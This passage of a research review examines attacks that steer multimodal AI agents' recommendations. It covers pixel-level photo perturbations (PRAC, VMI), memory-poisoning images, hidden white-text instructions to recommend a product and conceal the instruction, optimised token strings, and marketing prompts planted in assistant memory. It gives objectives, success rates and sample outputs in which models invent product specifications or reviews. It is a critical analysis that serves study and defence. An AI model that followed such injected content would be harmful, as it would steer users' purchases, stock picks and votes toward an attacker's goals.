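PRAC has the highest rate in every row, by at least 14 points. Its advantage is greatest on Qwen with the action-only prompts, where direct output training falls to 32.5%. Direct output training raises the probability of a particular piece of reasoning, which may have little effect on an agent that writes no reasoning. Four other wordings of the shopper's request changed PRAC's results by at most about one point.

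This comparison is fairer than the one between Phi and Image Hijacks. Seip and Hein gave direct output training the same target text and single-position start as PRAC, and also trained it on all five positions with changing rivals. They note that training for only one position would have cut its success by about 80%. They don't mention giving it the final choice among 20 candidates, but PRAC does almost as well without that step, so it can't explain the 23-point gap.

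The result for EvoCUA with the detailed prompts is weak because EvoCUA often scrolled down to look for more products instead of choosing one. It made no choice in 38% of trials on clean pages and 30% of trials under attack. If it had chosen the attacker's product in all of those clean trials and in none of those attack trials, the two selection rates would be almost equal, at 50.9% and 51.0%. Under the same worst-case assumption, PRAC stays at least 26 points ahead in all other rows.

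Using a larger model gave only limited protection. With the same settings, PRAC reached 93% to 99.5% on the versions of Qwen3-VL with 2 and 4 billion parameters, and 72% to 80% on the version with 32 billion. Seip and Hein suspect that the attack needs more search steps on the largest model, but they did not test this.

### Why a 20% average does not mean indifference

With clean photos, the agents picked the target product about one time in five, which is roughly the average the test would produce whether they chose at random among the five products or had very strong preferences. An agent that always clicks the first product would pick the target on exactly a fifth of the pages, because the target appears in each position equally often. An agent that chooses only by product would pick some targets nearly always and others never, but its average would also tend to be about a fifth, because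 the targets and rivals come from the same categories.

With action-only prompts and clean photos, Qwen and Kimi nearly always chose the first result. The target's position explained 97% of the variation in whether Qwen chose it, and all of the variation for Kimi. Position explained only 7% for GLM, whose selection rate varied widely across products, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points.

PRAC therefore had to overcome a fixed tendency to choose by position in some models and a tendency to avoid particular products in others. It largely overcame the first, since position never explained more than 42% of the variation under attack. Product differences mattered more. Photos that a model often picked when they were unaltered tended to reach higher selection rates under attack, except on Kimi, where nearly every attack succeeded. A seller whose product agents rarely pick would probably gain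 less from the attack than the averages suggest.

### A booking site with prices and ratings

Seip and Hein repeated the test on a copy of Airbnb's search page, where the agent had to book a place in London for two people. The page showed eight listings in two rows, each with a photo, location, rating, title, room type and price. Each listing took up 4.9% of the page. They attacked the photos of ten listings, using 4,000 search steps for each. They chose the competing listings so that the attacked ones were about average in price and rating overall.

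| Selection success rate, per cent | Qwen3-VL | GLM-4.6V | Kimi-VL | EvoCUA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAC | 89.4 | 25.5 | 54.1 | 33.0 | 50.5 |
| Direct output training | 42.1 | 17.3 | 42.1 | 23.8 | 31.3 |
| Clean photo | 8.8 | 9.8 | 13.9 | 12.4 | 11.2 |

One sentence in the paper gives the mean for direct output training as 21.2%, but the four models' results average 31.3%.

PRAC's mean combines very different results across models. Qwen is almost as easy to steer as in the webshop, while GLM's rate falls from about 80% to 25.5%. The three models other than Qwen average 37.5%, which is still about three times their clean rate, but the agent usually booked a different listing.

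Seip and Hein don't explain GLM's drop. The model may have given more weight to prices and ratings, which the attacker can't change, but the photo was also smaller, appeared alongside more competing products, and could be in more positions. Testing the same page without prices and ratings would help separate these causes.

Neither test measures how much worse a deal the user gets. Every item in the webshop suited the request equally well, and the booking results don't show whether the attack could make an agent choose a clearly overpriced or badly rated place. Each page also contained only one altered photo. If several sellers used PRAC, they would compete for limited attention, and the gains would presumably shrink.

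### Which parts of the method matter

Seip and Hein removed parts of PRAC one at a time and attacked Qwen with 12 of the product photos. The table gives the selection success rate in per cent.

| Version | General prompt | Detailed, with reasoning | Action only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PRAC | 98.6 | 98.2 | 86.0 |
| Without the agent's earlier steps | 80.7 | 85.3 | 60.0 |
| With all text tokens | 86.0 | 90.5 | 76.5 |
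| With all attention heads | 97.6 | 97.7 | 76.5 |
| Attention in the second-last layer only | 97.2 | 93.1 | 70.2 |
| Without the single-position start | 95.4 | 95.0 | 72.7 |
| Without the final choice among candidates | 95.8 | 97.5 | 87.3 |

Including the agent's earlier steps when optimising the photo matters most. Without them, the attacker optimises it for a model with only one screenshot in context, whereas the real agent also has several older screenshots and its own notes. The attacker therefore needs to know how agents reach the page, but only roughly, since the images also worked with prompts that led to somewhat different steps.

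Selecting the relevant text tokens has the next largest effect. Removing most of the other parts makes little difference when the agent writes its reasoning, but lowers the score by 10 to 16 points when it only acts. The final choice among candidates has little effect, and the simpler version did slightly better with action-only prompts. The test used only 12 photos, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful.

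The pixel budget matters more than any of these. At 4/255, the rates on the same photos fell to 60.3%, 64.0% and 36.3%, though Seip and Hein did not adjust the search for the smaller budget. Even at 8/255, ordinary JPEG compression removes most of the effect, and an attacker who accounts for compression during training recovers only part of the loss.

Another comparison suggests that adding attention to the objective isn't enough. Chameleon, an earlier attack on screen-reading agents, combines direct output training with a term that draws attention to the attacker's image. Seip and Hein's version had a mean selection rate of only 31.1%. It measured attention in one layer and changed the position and all the rivals at every step. They think these constant changes left the search without a consistent direction. They also used a budget of 8/255, a quarter of the original.

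### How TRAP can score both 100% and 17.6%

*TRAP* (Kang, Yeon and Singh, 2025) had already reported 100% success in steering a model's choice between images without using the victim model's weights. When Seip and Hein ran TRAP in their webshop, agents chose its images 17.6% of the time, less often than the clean photos. The 100% and 17.6% figures are not directly comparable because they measure different things.

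TRAP redraws a picture so that it matches flattering words such as "luxury" or "premium quality". It relies on CLIP, which represents pictures and captions as vectors and places a picture close to the captions that fit it. The attacker starts from the vector of the target picture and searches for a new vector $e$ that lowers this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(e) = \lambda_1\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x', x) + \lambda_2\,\big(1 - \cos(e, e_{\text{text}})\big) + \lambda_3\,\|e_{\text{dist}} - e_{\text{dist}}^{\text{target}}\|^2$$

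The first term uses LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, to keep the new picture $x'$ similar to the original $x$. The second moves the vector towards the flattering words. The third preserves features unrelated to those words, such as the object's colour and shape, which a separate small network extracts. The $\lambda$ values weight the three terms. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then turns the result into a picture. Each pixel may change by any amount.

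After each of up to 20 rounds, the TRAP attacker shows the victim model the new picture alongside the competing pictures and counts how often the model picks it. The attacker therefore needs repeated access to the model's answers, and knows which pictures the new one will appear with. A PRAC attacker needs the model's weights but doesn't know the competing pictures.

Kang and colleagues tested TRAP on 100 pictures from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. They first made a poor version of each picture so that the model would seldom choose it. They then joined the attacked picture and three rivals into a strip, in random order, and asked the model to pick one, repeating this 100 times per picture. They counted TRAP as successful on a picture if the model picked it more than 25% of the time, the rate for a random choice among four.

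TRAP's 100% success rate on LLaVA, Gemma 3 and Mistral Small means that each model selected every picture more often than chance. If a model had selected each picture in 30 of its 100 trials, TRAP's success rate would still be 100%, but the selection success rate would be 30%.

The threshold is also easy to pass because the search stops as soon as one picture exceeds it. If a model has a 25% chance of picking a picture, it has about a 45% chance of picking it more than 25 times in 100 trials by luck, and the attacker has up to 20 rounds. Kang and colleagues report that success remained high when they raised the threshold, so luck probably doesn't account for most of the result. In their later conference presentation, they list six models, including GPT-4o, and two more sets of pictures.

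The webshop was a much harder setting for TRAP than its original evaluation. Seip and Hein point out that the competing images in that evaluation were generated from the same description as the target, and that the model only had to answer with a letter. In the webshop, agents had to choose between photos of real products on a full page. TRAP also changed the products visibly and often made them look unnatural, which probably explains why agents avoided them.

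Seip and Hein's version of TRAP may also have been weaker than the original. They matched the pictures to a caption of the product, which may contain no flattering words, and tuned them on choices between four images before testing them on pages with five products. The 17.6% result shows that this version doesn't transfer to their shop, but it doesn't contradict the original result on strips of four pictures.

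### A changed preference or a narrowed view

PRAC could change which product an agent prefers in two ways. The altered photo might lead the model to rate the product more highly, or the model might take in less about the rival products and choose the target because it has few alternatives to consider. Seip and Hein favour the second explanation and describe PRAC as isolating the target as the only possible candidate.

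The table shows where the model's attention went during the webshop trials. It gives the photo's share of the attention on the screenshot and the average rank of the chosen product when the five products are ordered by the attention their photos receive. An average rank of 1 means the model always chose the product whose photo received the most attention.

| Model | Photo's share, clean | Photo's share, PRAC | Rank of choice, clean | Rank of choice, PRAC |
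|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 7.3% | 20.4% | 1.87 | 1.09 |
| GLM-4.6V | 6.8% | 21.0% | 1.47 | 1.26 |
| Kimi-VL | 4.7% | 27.6% | 1.43 | 1.03 |
| EvoCUA | 6.7% | 15.7% | 2.19 | 1.30 |

PRAC raises the photo's share of attention by a factor of 2.4 to 5.8, as it was optimized to do. On clean pages, the models also tend to choose products that receive more attention. For all four models, the chosen product's average attention rank is well below 3, the average expected from random choice. The paper gives this random average as 2.5, which is too low for ranks from 1 to 5.

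This link doesn't show that attention drives the choice, since a model that has already settled on a product may attend to its photo while writing its name. Seip and Hein also report that models whose clean choices follow attention more closely are easier to attack, but the pattern is loose. Kimi and EvoCUA fit it at the two extremes, but Qwen is easier to attack than GLM even though its choices follow attention less closely.

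The attention shares also make it unlikely that the model ignores the other products. Even under attack, 72% to 84% of its attention on the screenshot falls outside the attacker's product, though some of that goes to menus and empty space. Products that agents already liked were also easier to promote. If the model were ignoring the rivals, the product's original appeal should hardly matter.

Changing the pixels alters both the attention that the model gives the photo and the values, the information it receives once it attends to the photo. The altered values might make the product look better. An experiment could separate the two effects by raising the attention weights directly without altering the photo. If the agent then chose the product as often as it does under the attack, attention alone would be enough to produce the result. Seip and Hein report no such test, nor did they ask the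 agents to describe the rival products after an attack.

If PRAC mainly narrows the model's view, a shopping agent might resist the attack by looking at each product on a separate page and scoring it before comparing. If the altered photo instead makes the product itself seem better, its score would still be inflated. Telling the agent to reconsider its choice did not bring any of the four models back to its clean rate.

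An agent's explanation of its choice does little to help a user check whether the choice was manipulated. In one published trial, Qwen wrote that it would judge sunglasses by "design, brand, and customer reviews", although the shop had no customer reviews. It then picked the attacker's pair, citing its stylish design and well-known brand.

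## Images that change advice many turns later

PRAC works while the altered photo is on the screen and the agent is choosing among the products around it. In a chat, an image can affect answers much later. Someone might upload a photo of a landmark, ask where it is, move on to questions about email and Wi-Fi, and eventually ask which stock to buy. Schlarmann and Hein made photos that leave the earlier answers mostly normal and then lead the model to recommend GameStop. They call the attack Visual Memory Injection (VMI).

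### Why an old image still has influence

A multimodal model computes each reply from its context, which contains the image, the user's earlier questions and its own earlier answers. Every reply therefore depends on the image, even if the user has stopped asking about it. An attacker can calculate how each pixel affects a word in the twentieth answer as easily as in the first.

The effect may still be weak, because the image tokens compete for attention with more text as the chat grows. If attention were spread evenly, LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens would receive 92% of it after a 50-token question, but only 5% after 10,000 tokens of conversation. Real attention is far from even, but *CoMemo* (Liu et al.) also describes how models neglect visual information and how its influence decays over long sequences. An attacker who wants to affect a late answer has to train the image for that.

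### A normal first answer and a later recommendation

The VMI attacker prepares two questions with an answer to each. The first is a likely opening question $t_a$ with a normal answer $y_a$, which Schlarmann and Hein call the anchor. The second is a trigger question $t_b$, such as "Which stock should I buy?", with the attacker's message $y_b$. The search then looks for an altered version $\tilde{x}$ of the image $x$ that makes both answers likely:

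$$\max_{\tilde{x}} \; \log p(y_a \mid t_a, \tilde{x}) + \log p(y_b \mid c^{(k)}, t_b, \tilde{x}), \qquad \|\tilde{x} - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The first term keeps the opening answer normal. Without it, the search could raise the probability of the GameStop message after every question, as in the fixed-sentence attack of Bailey and colleagues, and the user would notice at once. For everyday photos, $y_a$ is the model's caption for the unaltered photo. For landmarks, it is the correct name and location, so the altered photo might help a model identify a place it would otherwise get wrong.

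The second term produces the recommendation. Its context $c^{(k)}$ changes during training so that the image doesn't depend on the trigger coming at a particular point. At first the context contains only the opening exchange. Every five steps the search adds another question and answer until the trigger is the eighth question, then returns to the opening exchange alone. One cycle through the seven lengths takes 35 steps, so a search of 2,000 steps completes 57 cycles.

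Neither term covers the answers in between. For example, the attacker never trains the model to leave GameStop out of an explanation of curling, so only testing can show whether the model leaves it out.

### How the researchers tested it

Schlarmann and Hein attacked three open models with about 8 billion parameters each: Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. They used two sets of 20 images and limited the change to each pixel value to 8/255 of the full range.

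| Topic | Images | Opening request | Attacker's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Everyday scenes | A short caption | Motorola Moto G56 |
| Car | Everyday scenes | A short caption | Apple iCar, which does not exist |
| Election | Landmarks | The name of the place | National Freedom Party |
| Stock | Landmarks | The name of the place | GameStop |

Up to 25 unrelated questions came between the opening request and the trigger, for a total of up to 27 turns, compared with at most 8 in training. The questions came from three lists. One covers mixed topics, and its first six questions were also part of the training. The other two, another mixed list and a connected conversation about planning a holiday, were entirely new. The models wrote every answer afresh with the altered image in context, so an odd early answer could affect later ones.

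An attack succeeds only if the model gives the recommendation and none of the earlier answers reveals it. For $N$ images, the combined success rate is

$$\mathrm{SR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} s_{\text{target},j} \; s_{\text{context},j}$$

A program sets both scores to 0 or 1 by looking for keywords. In the stock test, the final answer must contain "GameStop" and must not contain the names of certain other companies, such as Nvidia, or phrases such as "not buy GameStop". The earlier answers must not contain "GameStop" or its ticker symbol, GME.

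These rules are strict in some ways. A reply that recommends the Motorola over a Samsung counts as a failure because it names a competitor. The attack also fails if the model mentions the iCar in response to a supposedly unrelated question about what to consider when buying a used car, although few users would find that suspicious. But a recommendation with serious warnings attached still counts as a success. In one published conversation, Qwen3-VL's reply includes an instruction to buy GameStop immediately, followed by a warning that the stock is highly volatile and a suggestion to consult a financial adviser.

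Four people checked 28 final answers and 28 earlier ones, all from conversations the program had marked as successful. They agreed with the program every time. This is good evidence that the program rarely counts a failure as a success, but it can't show how many successes the program missed.

The participants also judged 95.2% of the earlier answers helpful and appropriate. Schlarmann and Hein report no such rating for unaltered images, so the attack may not have caused the problems in the other 4.8%.

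Some of the published answers are strange in ways the keyword check doesn't detect. When asked how to organise an email inbox, Qwen2.5-VL first explained that the user couldn't organise it with the picture. When asked about affordable holidays in Europe, it suggested Seville, where the landmark in the photo stands. An attentive user might wonder why the model kept bringing up the photo.

### How long the effect lasted

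Schlarmann and Hein report successful attacks for every model and every topic, including after all 25 intervening questions and in conversations of more than 10,000 tokens. The attack also worked with both lists of new questions. Success is plotted against the number of turns, but there is no table of rates, so the size of the effect at each turn is hard to state precisely.

Qwen3-VL was generally harder to attack than the older Qwen2.5-VL. The paper calls LLaVA-OneVision the "least robust" model in the holiday conversation and then, as if by contrast, the "most susceptible" in most of the others. These phrases mean the same thing, so one of them is probably a mistake.

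Each set has only 20 images, so one image changes a success rate by 5 percentage points. If 10 of the 20 attacks succeed, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 30% to 70%, so small differences between the models could easily be due to chance.

An attacker doesn't need a high average success rate, because someone with a copy of the model can make many images and post only the ones that work. If each image had a 30% chance of working (an invented figure), a batch of ten would contain at least one working image 97% of the time. But the models' output is partly random, so an image that works once may fail in the next conversation, and the attacker would have to test the best candidates repeatedly.

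The attacker trains the image to produce a single sentence, but the models often add reasons. Qwen2.5-VL praised the iCar's "proprietary engine" and gave a long list of specifications for the Motorola phone, which was released after the model. Schlarmann and Hein found that most of these specifications were invented. Qwen3-VL described the National Freedom Party as progressive in one conversation and as opposed to unnecessary regulation in another. Reasons like these could make the advice more convincing to a user who doesn't check them.

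Sometimes the model's explanation undermines its advice. In one published example, Qwen3-VL recommended the "Apple iMac" as a new car and then pointed out that the iMac is a desktop computer. The paper presents its examples as successful attacks, but this one would fail the paper's keyword check, which requires the words "Apple iCar".

### Which parts of the training matter

To find out what makes the effect last, Schlarmann and Hein built the attack up in stages on Qwen3-VL with the stock recommendation.

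| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | Almost always fails after the first turn and reveals the target most often |
| Recommendation and normal first answer | Reveals the target much less, but helps only in very short conversations |
| The same, with a fixed context of eight turns | Works considerably better across conversation lengths |
| Full VMI, with a changing context | Works best, especially after several turns |

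Results from the simplest version confirm that an image can be in the context without having a lasting effect. This version scored poorly partly because the model mentioned GameStop early, but also because it seldom gave the recommendation when the trigger came. Varying the context length raised the share of conversations that ended in the recommendation, but early mentions were no rarer than with a fixed length.

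When the target appeared too soon, it was nearly always near the start of the conversation. An attacker could therefore use a short test to find and discard most of the images that cause this problem.

The attack was moderately successful after 500 training steps and much more successful after 2,000. Training for 8,000 steps brought no consistent further gain, and the results for the holiday conversation got worse. Schlarmann and Hein attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the image fit the training conversations too closely.

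They also replaced each opening and trigger question with three rewordings, and success fell only slightly. VMA did much worse when Wang, Liu and colleagues reworded its questions, although it had to produce an exact reply and VMI only has to produce certain keywords. The new trigger questions were all short, direct requests for advice, such as "Which phone should I get?" The test doesn't cover requests that state a budget or ask for a comparison of two particular products, which real users often make.

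### One message compared with a general slant

Phi changes a model's output preferences across many questions about an image, for example by making it more critical of a city in a photograph. VMI makes the model give one chosen recommendation on one topic, which can be unrelated to the image. The recommendation still fits the question, since a request for a phone or a stock has many plausible answers.

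Phi trains on many pairs of opposing answers, whereas VMI trains on one recommendation and never directly lowers the probability of a rival product. VMI's training is closer to forcing the model to output a fixed sentence, which Bailey and colleagues found far easier than changing a belief. This may be part of the reason VMI works with half of Phi's pixel budget. The two attacks also have different success criteria and were run on mostly different models, so the budgets don't show which method is stronger.

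A user would probably find VMI harder to notice at first, because its early answers look ordinary, while a Phi image slants the first answer about the picture. But a gloomy description may pass as an opinion, whereas VMI's later instruction to buy a particular stock immediately is conspicuous. Nobody has shown that Phi's slant survives a long conversation, since Lan and colleagues asked only single questions.

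No one has tried either attack in a conversation where the user uploads several images. A second photo would add image tokens and might weaken the first one's influence, or two altered photos might promote competing products. Other images may matter, since PRAC worked less well when Seip and Hein left the agent's earlier steps, including its old screenshots, out of the training.

VMI also tested the models on their own, without web search. A chat service that searches the web before recommending a car might discover that the iCar doesn't exist.

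### Images in an assistant's long-term memory

A VMI image loses its influence when the user starts a new conversation without it. But some assistants save text and images from past conversations and retrieve them when they seem relevant. *Visual Inception* (Qian, 2026) tested whether an altered photo saved this way could change a shopping assistant's later recommendations.

The photo has to be retrieved before it can influence anything. The assistant uses an encoder $E$ to turn queries and saved items into vectors, then looks for saved items whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the query's. The attack therefore lowers this loss for the altered photo $x'$, along with two others that bring the photo closer to the attacker's chosen concept and limit how different it looks:

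$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(E(x'), E(Q))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \exp\big(\cos(E(m), E(Q))/\tau\big)}$$

Here $Q$ is a query the user might make later, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of saved items. The constant $\tau$ is 0.07, which makes the loss sensitive to small differences in similarity. If one item's cosine similarity to the query is 0.07 higher than another's, its term is $e$ (about 2.7) times as large.

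Qian tested the attack on a simulated assistant in 1,000 sessions of shopping, interior design and travel planning. The final recommendation matched the attacker's goal 85.1% of the time. In 82.3% of cases, it also passed further checks for whether the match was due to the altered photo, which included a comparison with the result when the photo was missing from memory.

The lower figure is more informative, because a recommendation counts as a match if its text is similar enough to a description of the goal, and the goal can be a whole category, such as home office furniture. A model would probably recommend office furniture to someone who asks for a desk anyway, and the main results don't include a match rate for unaltered photos.

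The attacker may also need more information than Qian's description suggests. Qian calls the attack black-box because the attacker makes the photo with publicly available encoders. But the loss compares the photo with the other items in the user's memory, and a fifth of the training queries come from a log of earlier queries. An outsider would normally have access to neither the memory nor the log. In *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026) compare memory attacks and do not classify Qian's as black-box. However, this also helps them present their own attack, which targets false recall, as the first of its kind.

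The photo still influenced the assistant when the assistant used a different encoder from the one on which Qian had made the photo. With a fixed set of saved items, success attributable to the photo averaged 81.2% with the original encoder and 68.8% with a different one. Qian's results come from a mock shop and don't show how often a photo planted by a stranger would end up in a real user's memory.

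## Steering preferences with text and visible content

A seller can influence a model's recommendations with ordinary tools, without optimising any pixels. They can change the product description, the composition of a photo, or any saved notes from earlier conversations that the model may use.

### Text written to win a recommendation

Two groups showed in 2024 that text on a product page can change what a model recommends. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) attacked commercial services, including the search engines Bing Copilot and Perplexity. They published 50 web pages about invented cameras, books and news outlets. On some pages, they hid an instruction in tiny white text that told the model to recommend only that product and not to mention the instruction.

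They then asked Bing to choose between the invented cameras and real ones from makers such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended the invented camera 34.0% of the time without the hidden text and 59.4% of the time with it, slightly more often than the real cameras (57.9%). The requests named the researchers' own website, because new pages would not otherwise have appeared in the search results. The figures therefore show the text's effect once a model reads the page, and a real seller would first have to get the page into the search results.

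Some of the attacks contained no instruction. For plugins, the outside tools that a chatbot can call, wildly exaggerated claims in the description were enough to make GPT-4 or Claude 3 choose the attacker's tool, but simply calling it the best source of news was not. When several sellers attacked at once, each did better than if it had not attacked, but the models recommended all of them less often than if nobody had. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything in that situation.

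Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, used the model's weights instead. They gave Llama 2 a list of ten invented coffee machines and asked for an affordable one. They added a string of tokens to the description of a $199 machine that the model almost never recommended. A search swapped these tokens one at a time to make the model more likely to list that machine first, and after 100 rounds the machine came first.

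The string's effect depended heavily on the order of the products. When Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled the list in 200 tests, the string improved the machine's rank in only about 40% of them and usually made no difference in the rest. The string for an $89 machine that normally came second lowered its rank about as often as it raised it. Also shuffling the list during the search for the strings made both much more reliable. Seip and Hein similarly had to vary the photo's position when they trained PRAC.

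A person reading the page would notice these strings because they are gibberish. *StealthRank* (2025) describes a search for fluent text that also avoids giveaway phrases such as "must rank".

### Weights help less than a good rewrite

Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Bench*, compared 15 ways of changing a description so that a language model ranks the item higher. They used 729 items, put each list into ten random orders, and took the item's median rank before the change ($r_b$) and after it ($r_a$). For a list of $L$ items, the gain is

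$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_b - r_a}{L - 1}$$

so an item that climbs from last place to first scores 1. The three methods that optimise a string on the model's weights, including those of Kumar and Lakkaraju and *StealthRank*, scored between 0.013 and 0.031. The six strongest plain rewrites, by a language model that never saw the ranking model, scored between 0.079 and 0.125. In a list of ten, 0.125 means an average climb of just over one place, and 0.031 about a quarter of a place. The largest gains came from trying many additions on the deployed system and keeping the best.

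The optimised strings did badly because the attacker had the weights but not the ranking system's prompt. But one of the three methods reached 0.18 on one of the five collections, so such strings sometimes work with a prompt they weren't optimised for. Nimase and colleagues also found that the evaluation script alone could change a method's measured gain fivefold, which makes success rates from separate papers very hard to compare.

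This matters for the much larger effects that Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*. They took lists of ten products from Amazon's search results and tried to promote the last one. A language model drafts an argument for the product, the attacker adds it to the product's description, and the target model ranks the list. If the ranking is still too far from the one the attacker wants, the language model revises the argument and the attacker tries again.

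With the best style of added text, the product listed last rose to first place in 80.3% of cases, averaged over GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Grok 3. Without added text it never ranked first, because the models largely kept the products in their input order. This is good evidence that added text can steer the rankings of closed models. But the attacker tests each draft alongside the rival products, whereas a real seller can only guess which rivals a shopper's assistant will retrieve.

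### One string of text for many pictures

Text can also override what a model sees. Zeng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *GhostPrompt*, optimised a string that makes a model give a chosen reply when it follows a question about any of many different pictures. They imagine an attacker who posts it on a website for sharing prompts, where users copy it along with a useful template. The search, which needs the model's weights, solves

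$$\min_{\delta_t}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta_v}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta_v,\; q+\delta_t),\; y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $q$ the question, $f$ the model, $y$ the target reply and $\delta_t$ the added string. The inner step changes the picture by $\delta_v$ to make the string fail, and the outer step changes the string so that it still works. Alternating between these steps makes the string less likely to depend on details of the training pictures. Training on 1,000 ordinary pictures without the inner step gave clearly worse results.

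Tokens can't be changed by small amounts, so Zeng and colleagues gave each position in the string a weight for every token in the vocabulary. They adjusted these weights using gradients and kept the token with the highest weight at each position.

The string worked 57% to 64% of the time on MiniGPT-4, 54% to 61% on BLIP-2, 47% to 55% on InstructBLIP and 32% to 36% on LLaVA-1.5, across four target replies and pictures from two standard collections. All four models are old and open. One target was "Yes", which a model might well have answered anyway, and the published results don't include rates for questions without the string. Models answering "Yes" anyway can't explain the whole effect, since the string produced the odd reply "too late" nearly as often.

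GhostPrompt's output is closer to the fixed replies of Bailey and colleagues than to a slanted opinion. A forced "Yes" could still mislead someone who asks whether a hotel room looks clean. But the user can see the string, and the published example includes fragments such as "Tenyes yesy".

### Badges, positions and better photos

Shopping agents also respond to parts of a page that aren't designed as attacks. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop showing eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight product categories, they made 500 versions of the page with random positions, badges, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Because they assigned the badges at random, differences in product quality can't explain the badges' effects.

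They fitted a model in which each feature adds an amount $\beta$ to a product's appeal. If a product's chance of selection is $p$, adding the feature changes it to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\beta}}$$

For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge has a $\beta$ of 1.06, which raises a product's chance from 10% to 24.3%. The table gives the new percentage chance for a product that starts at 10%.

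| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3 | 19.9 | 42.6 |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4 | 20.3 | 16.0 |

The agents were slightly less likely to choose products labelled as advertising and much more likely to choose products the shop endorsed. On Gemini, the shop's endorsement badge could offset a 138% increase in a product's price.

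Position also affected the models' choices. With everything else equal, Claude chose a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, and an update to Gemini switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. These biases persisted when the models were told to ignore position. They also persisted when Allouah and colleagues replaced the page with a plain text list, so they don't come from how the models process images. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) separates a product's appeal from the effects of its label and position. Without that separation, either effect could be mistaken for a preference for the product.

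Sellers write their own product descriptions, though they don't control the shop's badges. Allouah and colleagues asked a second model to improve one product's description without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, while the best one raised the product's share by 23.6 points.

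The look of a photo can have a larger effect. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on pairs of photos of products, houses, hotels or job candidates. They used an image editor to make a photo more appealing without changing its subject. They showed each pair in both orders to catch choices that depended only on position. A single edit raised a photo's chance of being chosen by about 20 to 40 percentage points.

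The researchers then refined the edits over 10 to 30 rounds, with Gemini 3 Flash judging the results. Two of the three methods usually gained another 10 to 30 points. The nine models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a seller can use one model's judgments to make photos that other models favor.

In tests with 154 people, a single edit raised a photo's chance of being selected from about 30% to between 56% and 62%, a gain within the range found for the models. The two more successful refinement methods added only 8 to 13 percentage points for people, and one of those gains was not statistically significant. The later edits may therefore have matched the models' preferences better than people's, although the human tests were much smaller.

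### Notes planted in an assistant's memory

Some companies have already tried to make assistants favour them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, intended to plant a favourable note in the assistant's memory. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as, for example, a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts included whole passages of marketing copy.

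The companies were real businesses, including health and finance sites and one security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that anyone can add to a website.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure whether they affected recommendations, and its report does not say how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the note. Its story of an executive who signs a contract worth millions after such a click is hypothetical. Microsoft does show an invented website among an assistant's saved memories, so an assistant can be made to save such a note. But it also found that success varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier no longer occurred.

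The note could plausibly change recommendations, since the hidden text used by Nestaas and colleagues did so once a model had read it. To measure the effect, researchers could give two accounts the same history, plant the note in only one, and ask both for recommendations many times. A user who looks through the saved memories can find and delete the note because it is in plain words, unlike the altered photo that Qian planted in a simulated assistant's memory.

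### Where persuasion ends and hijacking begins

An honest photo taken in better light can change a model's output preference. Whether such a change counts as an attack has to depend on how it comes about, because if the change alone were enough, all successful advertising would count as an attack.

One possible test is whether the user, if told about the cause of the choice, would accept it as a reason. A clear photo of a tidy hotel room passes because it shows the user something true about the room. A pixel change of 8/255 to a photo of a T-shirt fails because the T-shirt looks the same and the change gives no information about it. Hidden white text fails for the same reason.

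A misleading photo also fails, but only once the user learns the facts. Some edits in *Visual Persuasion* added plants and better furniture to hotel rooms or put job candidates in business clothes. If the real room lacks that furniture, the photo is false. Cherep and colleagues count these edits as changes of presentation, but they acknowledge that the line between presentation and substance is fuzzy and that a model may have good reason to prefer the added amenities. Such a photo would also deceive a human shopper, so a ban on false advertising could cover it without mentioning AI.

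The same applies to one of the styles that Jin and colleagues tested, which imitates a customer's review with lines such as "After buying this item, I compared it to alternatives". A seller who uses this style is making up a customer. Anyone who opens the page can read the fake review, but a person who leaves the shopping to an agent may never open it, and would then be about as unlikely to notice the lie as a change to an image's pixels.

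People and models can read different things in the same image even when the text is legible. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) reports that multimodal models read only one of two legible layers of text in an image.

The test produces an awkward result for position, because no user would accept "it was in the top row" as a reason to buy a stapler, yet some product has to be in the top row. It seems fair to call this manipulation when a shop knows an agent's bias and sells the favoured position on that basis, but not when the layout is accidental. Intent therefore has to matter to some degree, though it is hard to establish from a web page.

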